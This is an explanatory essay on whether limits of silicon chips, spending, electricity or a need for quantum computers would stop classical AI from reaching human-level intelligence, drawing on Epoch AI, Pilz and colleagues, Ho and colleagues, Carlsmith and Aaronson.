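AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence* quotes Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, who argued in 2017 that the end of Moore's law would keep AI from overtaking people. The newest chips were then "10 nm". Windsor wrote that below about 5 nanometres "the laws of physics start to misbehave", so without a new kind of transistor the growth of computing power would "slow to a crawl". He concluded that superintelligence would then no longer be foreseeable. He did not suggest quantum computers as a solution.

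Factories were making "5 nm" chips by 2020, and TSMC began volume production of "2 nm" chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. Every leading AI chip still used CMOS ten years after Feldman (2016) wrote in *Down to the Wire for Moores Law* that the technology would hit a wall "sometime in the next decade".

Windsor was partly right about transistors. In January 2026, the industry analysts Wong, Koch and Chiang wrote in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in density, power use and cost "have slowed to a crawl". They also described the biggest boom in the chip industry's history, with customers ordering more than factories can produce. Windsor's larger mistake was to assume that AI could get more computing power only from smaller transistors.

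A more specific forecast has held up better. In 2020 Paolo Gargini, who led the industry's roadmap, told Samuel Moore that printing technology would reach its limit in about 2029 and that chipmakers would then have to stack transistors. Imec's 2026 plan schedules the move to stacked transistors only a few years later than Gargini predicted.

### Where AI's computing power came from

Moore's law, a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 8 over six years. The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster, at roughly four to five times a year according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. At 4.2 times a year, Epoch's central estimate for 2018 to 2024, computation grows by a factor of about 5,500 over six years. At five times a year, it grows by a factor of about 15,600. Moore's law would leave a factor of roughly 700 to 2,000 of this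 growth unexplained.

Most of the explanation comes from Pilz and colleagues, who collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 and measured how the ten most powerful changed over time. The table shows what their yearly rates amount to over six years.

| What grew | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, if they double every two years | 1.41× | 8× |
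| Speed of AI chips in general, with 16-bit numbers | 1.38× | 7× |
| Speed of each chip in the leading AI supercomputers | 1.6× | 17× |
| Number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers | 1.6× | 17× |
| Total speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 240× |
| Computation used to train the largest models | 4.2× to 5× | 5,500× to 15,600× |

Better chips and larger numbers of chips contributed about equally to the supercomputers' gains in speed. In 2019 the leading machine, the US government's Summit, had 27,648 AI chips. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 and was more than 50 times as fast. AI chips overall improved at almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. The leading supercomputers improved faster, partly because their owners bought the best chips available.

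The remaining growth has two main sources. The computing power of companies' supercomputers roughly tripled each year, faster than that of governments' and universities' machines, when Pilz and colleagues measured it by the fastest type of arithmetic each chip can do. Companies also ran each training job longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, which matches Epoch's central estimate. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the missing machines could hardly reduce a factor of thousands to 8.

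Chip design has also made neural networks faster. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which suits graphics processors because they do many calculations at once. Game developers had paid for this technology long before AI companies wanted it. Chips with units specialised for this multiplication can share one set of control circuits among many arithmetic units, which leaves more transistors for arithmetic.

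Neural networks also tolerate imprecise numbers. The size of the simplest multiplying circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues estimate about 300 transistors for a 4-bit multiplier and 4,800 for a 16-bit one. Between 2019 and 2025, AI training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones. Halving the number of bits lets a designer fit about four times as many multipliers into the same area without shrinking the transistors. Developers can't repeat this many more times, because a number must have at least one bit.

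Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100-era chip uses about 150 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) for one 16-bit operation. Fetching a single bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5,000 femtojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes roughly 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. Chipmakers have responded by packing processors and memory close together. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area its machines can print in one go. It plans to make packages 14 times that printable area by 2028, with room for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory.

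### How long spending and electricity can keep growing

Defenders of the argument could best reply that money and electricity will run out even if chips keep improving. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of a leading AI supercomputer grew by a factor of 1.9 each year and that its power demand doubled each year. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 prices and needed 13 megawatts, while Colossus cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American homes use.

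At those rates the leading machine of mid-2026 would cost about $16 billion and need about 750 megawatts. Electricity demand seems to have at least kept up with the trend, since IBM's Jerry Chow says the largest AI data centres need gigawatts, though a data centre can hold more than one supercomputer. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trend continues, the leading machine of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think companies could probably obtain the chips and the money. Power is the main constraint, because no existing industrial site uses that much, but a company could spread a training job over several sites.

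The trend can't continue for long after that. If costs still grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, by about 2040 a single machine would cost as much as the whole world now produces in a year. If its power demand still doubled every year, by about 2039 it would use as much electricity as the whole world does today. Growth at the present rate will probably end well before then.

This supports the premise that growth in AI's computing power will slow, but because of money and electricity more than the size of atoms. AI would still have a great deal of computing power after a slowdown. The 2030 machine that Pilz and colleagues project would be 100 times as fast as Colossus. Whether classical AI stalls below human level depends on how much computation human-level intelligence takes and how much more work engineers can get from each unit of electricity.

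Electricity has so far been a small part of the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running an H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price. If chips become much cheaper and electricity does not, electricity will become the main cost of computation.

### How much efficiency is left in silicon

Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, slightly above room temperature, this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2.) A gate in a present-day chip uses between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules each time it switches, at least 30,000 times the limit.

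No ordinary chip could get all the way there. At the limit, random heat would flip bits constantly, so a reliable switch needs at least ten times as much energy. A chip also has to charge its wires. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that an ordinary silicon chip could use for one 4-bit operation with the formula

E = N₁Q + N₂CLV²,

where N₁ is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the heat from each switch, N₂ is the number of wires that charge up, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. Several of these quantities are very uncertain. For example, the formula needs the number of switches per operation, which they put between 30 and 3,000, and they think the voltage could fall to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.1 volts. They drew random values from such ranges many times and looked at the spread of the results.

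Ho and colleagues' central estimate of silicon's efficiency limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100 after conversion to 16-bit numbers. They give even odds that the limit is higher. Their results imply a roughly two-in-three chance that it is between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

Pilz and colleagues found that AI supercomputers became 34% more efficient each year, mostly because of better chips. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 18 years. More recent plans suggest slower progress. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports that TSMC expects the energy efficiency of logic circuits in its high-performance chips to improve by a factor of 2.3 between its latest "3 nm" generation, from 2025, and A12 in 2029. At that rate, about 23% a year, the 207-fold improvement would take about 26 years. TSMC's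 figure doesn't include savings from some other changes, such as simpler number formats and shorter distances to memory.

These estimates leave room for much more computation. Pilz and colleagues project a 9-gigawatt site, which would draw 30 times as much power as Colossus. If it were eventually filled with chips at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit, it would do about 6,000 times as much computation per second as Colossus did in 2025, without a quantum computer.

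### Other successors to today's chips

Ho and colleagues restricted their estimate to today's kind of digital silicon chip, so 207 is not a limit on classical computing in general. They left out several designs that could improve on that figure, all of which are alternatives to quantum computers as successors to today's chips.

Stacking is the closest to production. In *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, imec expects stacked transistors to extend the roadmap to at least A3. Engineers could also build the upper layers from carbon nanotubes, which they can process at lower temperatures than silicon, so they don't damage the layer underneath. TSMC planned to start producing optical links, which carry data as light instead of current, inside chip packages in 2026. It claims that these links use half the power of a plug-in module on the circuit board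 and have a tenth of the delay. They only move data, so ordinary transistors still do the calculations.

Analogue chips would use the physical behaviour of electric currents to do the arithmetic. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up. A grid of adjustable resistors can therefore multiply a whole table of numbers in one step, in the same place where it stores them, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. The results are less exact than digital ones, but neural networks can tolerate some error.

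Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons exchange brief pulses. In 2016 Feldman described two such projects. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, aimed to simulate a billion neurons with a million small processors, and BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, used custom circuits. Karlheinz Meier, who led the Heidelberg project, thought such machines were unsuitable for general computing but useful for machine learning.

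Reversible computing could in principle go below the Landauer limit, which applies only when a computer erases information. An ordinary AND gate erases information whenever it outputs 0, because the output doesn't reveal which inputs were 0. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards and can recover most of the energy it uses instead of releasing it as heat. Quantum gates are also reversible, but a classical computer can have this advantage without superpositions. Ho and colleagues warn that reversible circuits would require a substantial redesign of today's chips.

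Nobody knows which of these designs will work at scale. At the 2016 conference that Feldman covered, Intel's Josh Fryman said that a true replacement for CMOS would take 10 to 15 years to commercialise after its discovery. Brooks observes that many unusual computers failed because ordinary chips, improving every two years, soon overtook them. Now that ordinary chips improve more slowly, an unusual design has more time to succeed.

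Kressel thinks it highly likely that large quantum computers will one day be practical and will raise computing "to new heights of performance", but he doesn't connect this with AI. Feldman argued that quantum computers can't take over from Moore's law, because they process data in a separate way and have no comparable record of regular improvement. In the 1990s, Landauer doubted that anyone could overcome the errors in quantum computers. The Simons Foundation credits his scepticism with strengthening the field, which later developed quantum error correction.

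When Moore's law was at its height, nearly every program became faster or cheaper to run every two years, even if nobody changed its code. Quantum computers offer no such general improvement, so they could replace those lost gains for AI only if suitable quantum algorithms exist for learning and reasoning.

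## How much computation human-level intelligence takes

A limit on silicon chips would stop classical AI only if human-level intelligence needed more computation than that limit allows. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. Nvidia's H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so Colossus, with 200,000 chips of roughly that speed, does about 2 × 10²⁰. If chips reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate of silicon's limit, a 9-gigawatt site filled with them would do roughly 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 6,000 times as many as Colossus.

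The human brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, so most estimates start with it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task the brain can, given the right program. He considered only classical computers and set aside consciousness. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

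### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method of estimating the brain's computation counts the signals that pass between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to thousands of synapses. At each one, the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent each change with one addition.

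Carlsmith starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, because a single addition would not capture how the receiving neuron's response changes over time. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Older estimates often assumed that neurons fire much more often. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil assumed 10¹⁴ connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ in total. The brain's energy supply makes such high firing rates unlikely. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that if neurons in the cortex averaged even 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.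 With one signal per second instead of 100, Bostrom's method gives about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A simpler model that reproduces many of the same firing patterns takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Simulating learning takes more computation because the synapses change, but several experts Carlsmith consulted thought it would only about double the total.

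Single neurons could be more complicated than this. Researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict when one neuron will fire, and these networks use between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. If every neuron needed a network at the top of this range, simulating the whole brain would take 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate limited weight because nobody has shown that the networks must be so large.

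### Scaling up from the retina

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function programmers already knew how to reproduce. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

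Moravec's estimate depends on what he scales by. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate of 10¹³, based on comparing numbers of neurons. From it he predicted that a $10,000 computer would be fast enough by about 2020 or 2030. His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) also predicted that cheap machines would have sufficient hardware in the 2020s. According to Carlsmith, a chip that did 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000 by 2020, so the hardware arrived when Moravec predicted.

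The retina also does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating the path of a moving object and adapting to changes in light. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times his figure. Scaling these figures up to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher requirement. He is very unsure how the networks would scale to a whole retina, is wary of relying on a few studies he has not examined in depth, and thinks it plausible that the networks use more computation than the retina's job requires.

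### Choosing a level of detail

Another approach is to estimate the computation needed to simulate the brain physically. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating neurons in groups would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, simulating the spikes of individual neurons 10¹⁸, and simulating the random behaviour of single molecules 10⁴³. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain simulation, most participants placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and the cell's chemical metabolism, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

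The choice of level accounts for nearly all of that range. The participants were also thinking about copying a brain, which is a stricter goal than matching what it can do. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron can affect performance only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals could leave out most of the chemistry.

### Energy limits

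The brain uses about 20 watts. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows a device with that much power to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An operation on 8-bit numbers erases several bits, so an ideal conventional computer could do about 10²¹ such operations per second on 20 watts.

The brain could in principle exceed this figure, because reversible operations need not erase anything. But several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that the true requirement is probably far below it, partly because the brain's cells work much less efficiently than this.

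| Estimate | Operations per second | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | The whole brain works like the retina, in proportion to its size |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | Every synapse carries 100 signals per second |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Every connection does 200 calculations per second |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and at most 10¹⁹ | The lower figures scale up models of hearing and the cerebellum; the highest allows 1,000 calculations per synaptic event |
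| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ | The simulation must include everything down to the chosen level of detail |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Signals between cells are what matter, and most neurons fire less than once a second |

### A lifetime of thought and a training run

If the brain's computation is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 does as much arithmetic as a brain, and the H100 is no longer the fastest AI chip. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, matching the brain would take 100 H100s. Even 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he thinks is very unlikely to be too low, would take only about five machines like Colossus.

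Training a model takes computation separate from running it, and the nearest human equivalent is the computation a person's brain has done in their life so far. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much, to train Grok 4, a language model it released in 2025. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, thirty years come to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, thirty years of brain activity would equal about 2,000 such training runs.

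Grok 4 did not outperform people across nearly all mental work, although its training probably used more computation than a human brain does in its first thirty years. Either the estimate of the brain's computation is much too low, or the brain learns more from each operation than current training methods do. In the second case, the difference lies in the algorithms, and a better classical algorithm could remove it.

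### What the numbers leave out

Researchers can have enough computing power and still not know what program to run. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating the worm would take about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s even with the Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron, which is within a phone's capacity. But according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulation by 2020 that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Researchers did not know enough about how the neurons work, and they could not have learned it directly from a faster computer of any kind.

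In machine learning, developers search for a program by training, which takes far more computation than running the trained program. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. So estimates of how much computation a brain does each second are little help in estimating how much it would take to create an equivalent.

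The thirty-year comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Repeating that process by trial and error could take far more computation than any classical machine can perform. Engineers can instead design a network's structure and train it on what people have already written, so the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much they need.

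Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Storing one byte for each synapse would take between 100 and 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so this would require between about 1,250 and 12,500 chips, even if one chip could do the arithmetic. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths in his own brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

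The brain also moves a lot of information between cells. The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication capacity, and a comparison with existing computers suggested that it is equivalent to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Accounting for memory and communication therefore increases the number of chips needed from one to perhaps thousands, still far fewer than Colossus has.

### The brain's 20 watts

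An H100 uses 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, to do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Some people suspect that the brain's efficiency has a quantum explanation. Discover's *Can Quantum Physics Explain Consciousness?* reports that Hartmut Neven became interested in Hameroff's research because understanding the brain's efficiency could save Google a lot of money. He called it remarkable that the brain works "on just a spoonful of sugar a day".

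The brain's efficiency also has classical explanations. The brain stores memories in the same place where it uses them, which saves much of the energy needed to move data. Its neurons don't fire most of the time, and its synapses seem to need only a few bits of precision. Chip designers can copy all three features. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of silicon's limit, a 20-watt chip would do about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

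If the brain does 10¹⁷ operations per second, silicon at that efficiency limit would need about 340 watts to match it. That would matter for a robot with a small battery, but computers can be supplied with far more power than that.

### If microtubules compute

Stuart Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, counts about 10⁹ tubulins in each neuron's microtubules and supposes that each switches state 10⁷ times per second. Each neuron would then perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, and a brain of 10¹¹ neurons would perform 10²⁷. *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* compares the figure for one neuron with the roughly 10⁵ operations per second from its ordinary connections, so microtubules would multiply the brain's capacity by about 100 billion.

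If each switch counted as one FLOP, a single neuron would match ten H100s, and thirty years of brain activity would equal two billion Grok 4 training runs. Matching one brain would take about five million machines like Colossus. Even with chips at silicon's estimated limit, matching one brain would take more than 800 sites of 9 gigawatts each, together using about twice as much electricity as the world now uses. If these numbers were right, the argument that silicon chips will stop improving too early would look strong.

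Hameroff argues that microtubules deserve serious attention because single-celled animals such as *Paramecium* find food, avoid predators and mate without synapses, using microtubules to sense and move. This shows that a cell can control complicated behaviour from within, but not that it does 10¹⁶ operations per second. Published estimates of how much microtubules could compute also vary enormously. The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) gave 10²⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain, while Carlsmith lists 10²¹ from Tuszynski's work of the same year.

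Energy is a serious problem for the higher estimates. If each of 10²⁷ switches per second erased one bit, the Landauer limit would require about 3 megawatts, 150,000 times what the brain uses. Hameroff's estimate therefore requires nearly all the switching to be reversible. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* argues for a quantum brain, but it calculates that a brain working classically could process at most 6 × 10²⁰ bits per second.

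Carlsmith's point about signals also applies here. A neuron sends out roughly one spike per second, so most of the 10¹⁶ internal operations would have little effect on other cells. A single spike could carry the result of a long calculation, so this isn't a proof, but nobody has identified a mental task that depends on a neuron doing such a calculation.

Hameroff's count also assumes ordinary switching, without superpositions. He writes that such processing would still be "algorithmic and deterministic", and he uses quantum collapse to explain consciousness and free will. If people's abilities also depended on quantum computations in microtubules, a classical simulation could require far more than 10²⁷ FLOP/s, but the laboratory evidence so far does not show that microtubules compute at all.

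### How large the error would have to be

Silicon's limit would prevent even a 9-gigawatt site from running a human-level program only if the program needed more than about 10²⁴ FLOP/s. That is a billion times Carlsmith's best guess and ten million times the top of his main range.

The margin is smaller for training. Such a site could do about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in a year. That would be enough for a machine that learned as efficiently as a person, unless the brain does more than about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. If the machine needed 1,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, the threshold would fall to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is still 30,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. A machine that learned much less efficiently than that could still need more computation than the site could do in a year.

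Even an error of that size would not show that quantum computers are necessary, because all these methods estimate how much computation would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The same number would be enough for the new bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, a person who multiplies two large numbers mentally uses a vast number of spikes for a task that takes a computer one FLOP.

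A higher estimate of the brain's computation would therefore weaken the evidence that classical machines are sufficient, but it would not prove that they are insufficient. It would not by itself favour quantum computers either, because a quantum machine that had to carry out 10²⁷ operations per second one by one would be no more practical than a classical one.

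## Whether quantum algorithms would speed up learning and reasoning

A quantum computer outperforms a classical one only on tasks for which someone has found a quantum algorithm that needs far fewer steps. In *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, published in Nature Physics as *Read the fine print* (2015), Aaronson names two main uses with very large speed-ups: simulating quantum physics and chemistry, and breaking most of the codes that protect internet traffic. He also mentions a possible modest gain on hard optimisation problems. Since 2008, researchers have proposed quantum algorithms for machine learning, often with claims of exponential speed-ups. These algorithms matter most for AI, but many of them depend on conditions that real data may not meet.

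### Factoring, simulation and search

Shor's algorithm factors a number N by finding a repeating pattern. The user picks another number, a, that shares no factor with N, and considers the remainders after dividing a, a², a³ and so on by N. With N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. The numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. (Some choices of a fail, and the user tries another.)

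For a 2,048-bit number, the period can be almost as large as the number itself, so no classical computer could list the remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of exponents, then applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except near values that reveal the period.

Quantum computers are better suited to simulation, because they can represent a molecule's superpositions with their own, and the number of qubits they need grows only roughly in proportion to the system's size. Spiropulu and Neven report that Google's Willow processor recently calculated how information spreads through a quantum system, which helps determine the structure of molecules from magnetic resonance data. They call this the first AI-relevant algorithm on which a quantum computer has outperformed classical supercomputers.

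Lov Grover's search algorithm, from 1996, works on almost any problem where a computer can recognise a right answer, but it gives a much smaller speedup. Suppose one item among N is right. The quantum computer starts by giving every item the same amplitude, 1/√N. In each round, it changes the sign of the right item's amplitude, then replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average amplitude. With four items, every amplitude starts at 1/2. Changing one sign lowers the average to 1/4, and the replacement turns the three wrong amplitudes into 0 and the right one into 1. A million items take about 785 rounds, whereas a classical program checks about half a million items on average.

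A quantum computer can find one item in an unstructured list of N by consulting the list about √N times, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved the limit in a 1997 paper. Each consultation affects the computation only in proportion to the amplitude on the right item. Squared amplitudes add up to 1, so a typical item has an amplitude of at most about 1/√N, and the effect becomes large enough to measure only after about √N consultations.

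A quadratic speedup is of limited help with reasoning. Searching 10³⁰ possible chains of ten facts, the kind of task behind Welsh's claim, would still take Grover's algorithm about 10¹⁵ rounds. A classical program that has learned to consider only the ten most promising candidates for each link has 10¹⁰ chains to check. A quantum computer could search those in about 100,000 rounds, but an ordinary computer can also manage a search of that size.

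Most experts don't expect any quantum algorithm to solve the hardest problems in NP efficiently, and Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that better-than-quadratic speedups in optimisation exist only for very specific problems. People can't perfectly solve large instances of the hardest NP problems either, so a machine could exceed human intelligence without doing so.

### Solving linear equations

Much of machine learning consists of linear algebra, so a fast quantum method for linear equations could be useful in many places. In 2008 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd invented one, now called HHL after their initials. The problem is to find a list of n numbers, x, that satisfies Ax = b, where A is an n × n table of known numbers and b is a known list. A classical computer needs n steps just to write down the answer. The number of steps HHL takes can grow only with the logarithm of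 n, because it stores the n numbers as amplitudes, a trillion of which fit into 40 qubits.

The computer first prepares a state whose amplitudes are the entries of b. It then simulates a quantum system that behaves according to A, which separates b into components that A only stretches or shrinks, each by its own factor. Dividing each component by its factor leaves a state whose amplitudes are the entries of x. Aaronson lists four conditions for an exponential speed-up:

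1. The machine must be able to load b quickly. If loading takes a number of steps proportional to n, or to any fixed power of n, the exponential gain disappears.
2. It must be able to simulate the system described by A quickly. One case where this works is when each row of A has only a few entries other than zero.
3. The ratio between A's largest and smallest stretching factors must stay small, because the running time grows almost in proportion to it.
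4. The user must need only a summary of x, such as its approximate overlap with another list. Finding one particular entry generally takes about n repetitions.

When Aaronson wrote, he knew of only one attempt to meet all four conditions in a real application. Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse had used HHL to calculate how smooth objects scatter electromagnetic waves. Their program computed A and b from the object's shape, so it had no large dataset to load. But they could not rule out that a classical algorithm would do the same restricted task almost as fast.

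Harrow and his colleagues proved that a system of linear equations can encode any quantum algorithm, including Shor's. HHL, their quantum algorithm for solving such systems, therefore has exponential speed-ups if any quantum algorithm does. Aaronson calls the equations the proof produces "extremely artificial" and says the speed-up arguably comes from the encoded algorithm instead of from HHL.

### QRAM and dequantization

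Most data for machine learning start out as ordinary bits, so many of these algorithms rely on quantum random access memory, or QRAM. This proposed device would receive a superposition of addresses and return a superposition of the data at those addresses. Spiropulu and Neven describe large-scale QRAM as "still aspirational". Aaronson adds that it must not need a separate processor for each number it stores. If it did, those processors could solve the equations classically, working in parallel, in about (log n)² steps.

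Even with QRAM, the quantum advantage may be small. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash designed a quantum algorithm that recommends products from a table of customers' preferences. It seemed exponentially faster than any classical method, but in 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that matches its speed up to a polynomial factor, as Pere (2025) explains in *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?*

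Tang's algorithm uses the same kind of data structure as the quantum one. For a list containing 3 and 4, the structure stores their squares, 9 and 16, and the total, 25. A quantum computer can use these numbers to prepare a state with amplitudes of 3/5 and 4/5. A classical program can use them to pick the first entry with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25, the same odds that measuring the quantum state would give. If a few patterns of taste explain most of the preference table, a modest number of these samples is enough to summarise the table and recommend a product.

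Researchers have since found similar classical algorithms for clustering, regression and several other tasks. Aaronson had already given a simple example in 2015. A quantum algorithm for deciding which of two groups an item belongs to took about log(mn)/ε steps, where m is the number of examples, n is the length of each and ε is the permitted error. Random sampling on a classical computer took about log(mn)/ε² steps under the conditions the quantum algorithm required, or about 100 times as many for an error of 1%.

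These results remove exponential advantages but leave polynomial speed-ups. Kerenidis (2026) points out in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* that these are sometimes large, and that the new classical algorithms seem slower in practice than the standard ones. Tang's approach also does not cover all of HHL, because a fast classical method for every system that HHL can solve would also factor large numbers quickly, which no known classical method can do. Still, its success with recommendations and clustering weakens the case for quantum speed-ups in AI, because these tasks are closer than factoring to what learning systems do.

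### The cost of training a neural network

Spiropulu and Neven compare how many steps classical and quantum computers need to train a neural network. They suppose that the network has about as many adjustable weights as there are training examples, n. A classical computer must run n examples through n weights on each pass through the data, so t passes take about t·n² steps. They cite a quantum algorithm for certain wide and deep networks that would take n + t·log n steps, where the first term is the number of steps needed to load the data into quantum random access memory (QRAM).

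For a trillion examples and one pass, n = 10¹² and t = 1. The classical computer takes 10²⁴ steps. The quantum computer takes 10¹² steps to load the data and about 40 to train the network, roughly a trillion times fewer in total. Training a second network on the same data would take another 10²⁴ steps on the classical computer and only about 40 more on the quantum computer.

The comparison requires a QRAM that can answer each query in about log n steps while correcting its own errors, and nobody has built one. Spiropulu and Neven say that how to build it at a reasonable cost is an open research question. The algorithm covers only certain networks, and they don't say that these include the ones behind language models. Their formula also treats a quantum step as equal to a classical step, although quantum steps are slower. It omits the accuracy of the result and the range of stretching factors,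 both of which affect HHL's running time.

Classical hardware can already do this training, so quantum hardware would only reduce the computation required, even if all the assumptions held. At full speed, Colossus could carry out 10²⁴ steps in under an hour and a half. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many steps.

### Quantum neural networks

Another approach avoids QRAM by feeding a quantum circuit one example at a time. The circuit's gates have adjustable angles, which work like a neural network's weights. The quantum computer runs the circuit and measures the output, and a classical computer then adjusts the angles to reduce the error. In *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning*, Chang and Cerezo (2025) call this the most popular approach in the field, but say it generally has no guarantee of success.

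The best-known obstacle is the barren plateau. To improve the circuit, the classical computer must estimate whether a small change in the angles raises or lowers the error. In many circuits, the change in error shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. With 50 qubits it can be around 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵. The uncertainty of an estimate falls only with the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting such a small change would take about 10³⁰ measurements.

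Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit to a small part of the exponentially large space of quantum states. But a classical computer can then usually simulate what happens in that part, which removes the reason for using a quantum computer. Chang and Cerezo report that most techniques for preventing barren plateaus have this effect.

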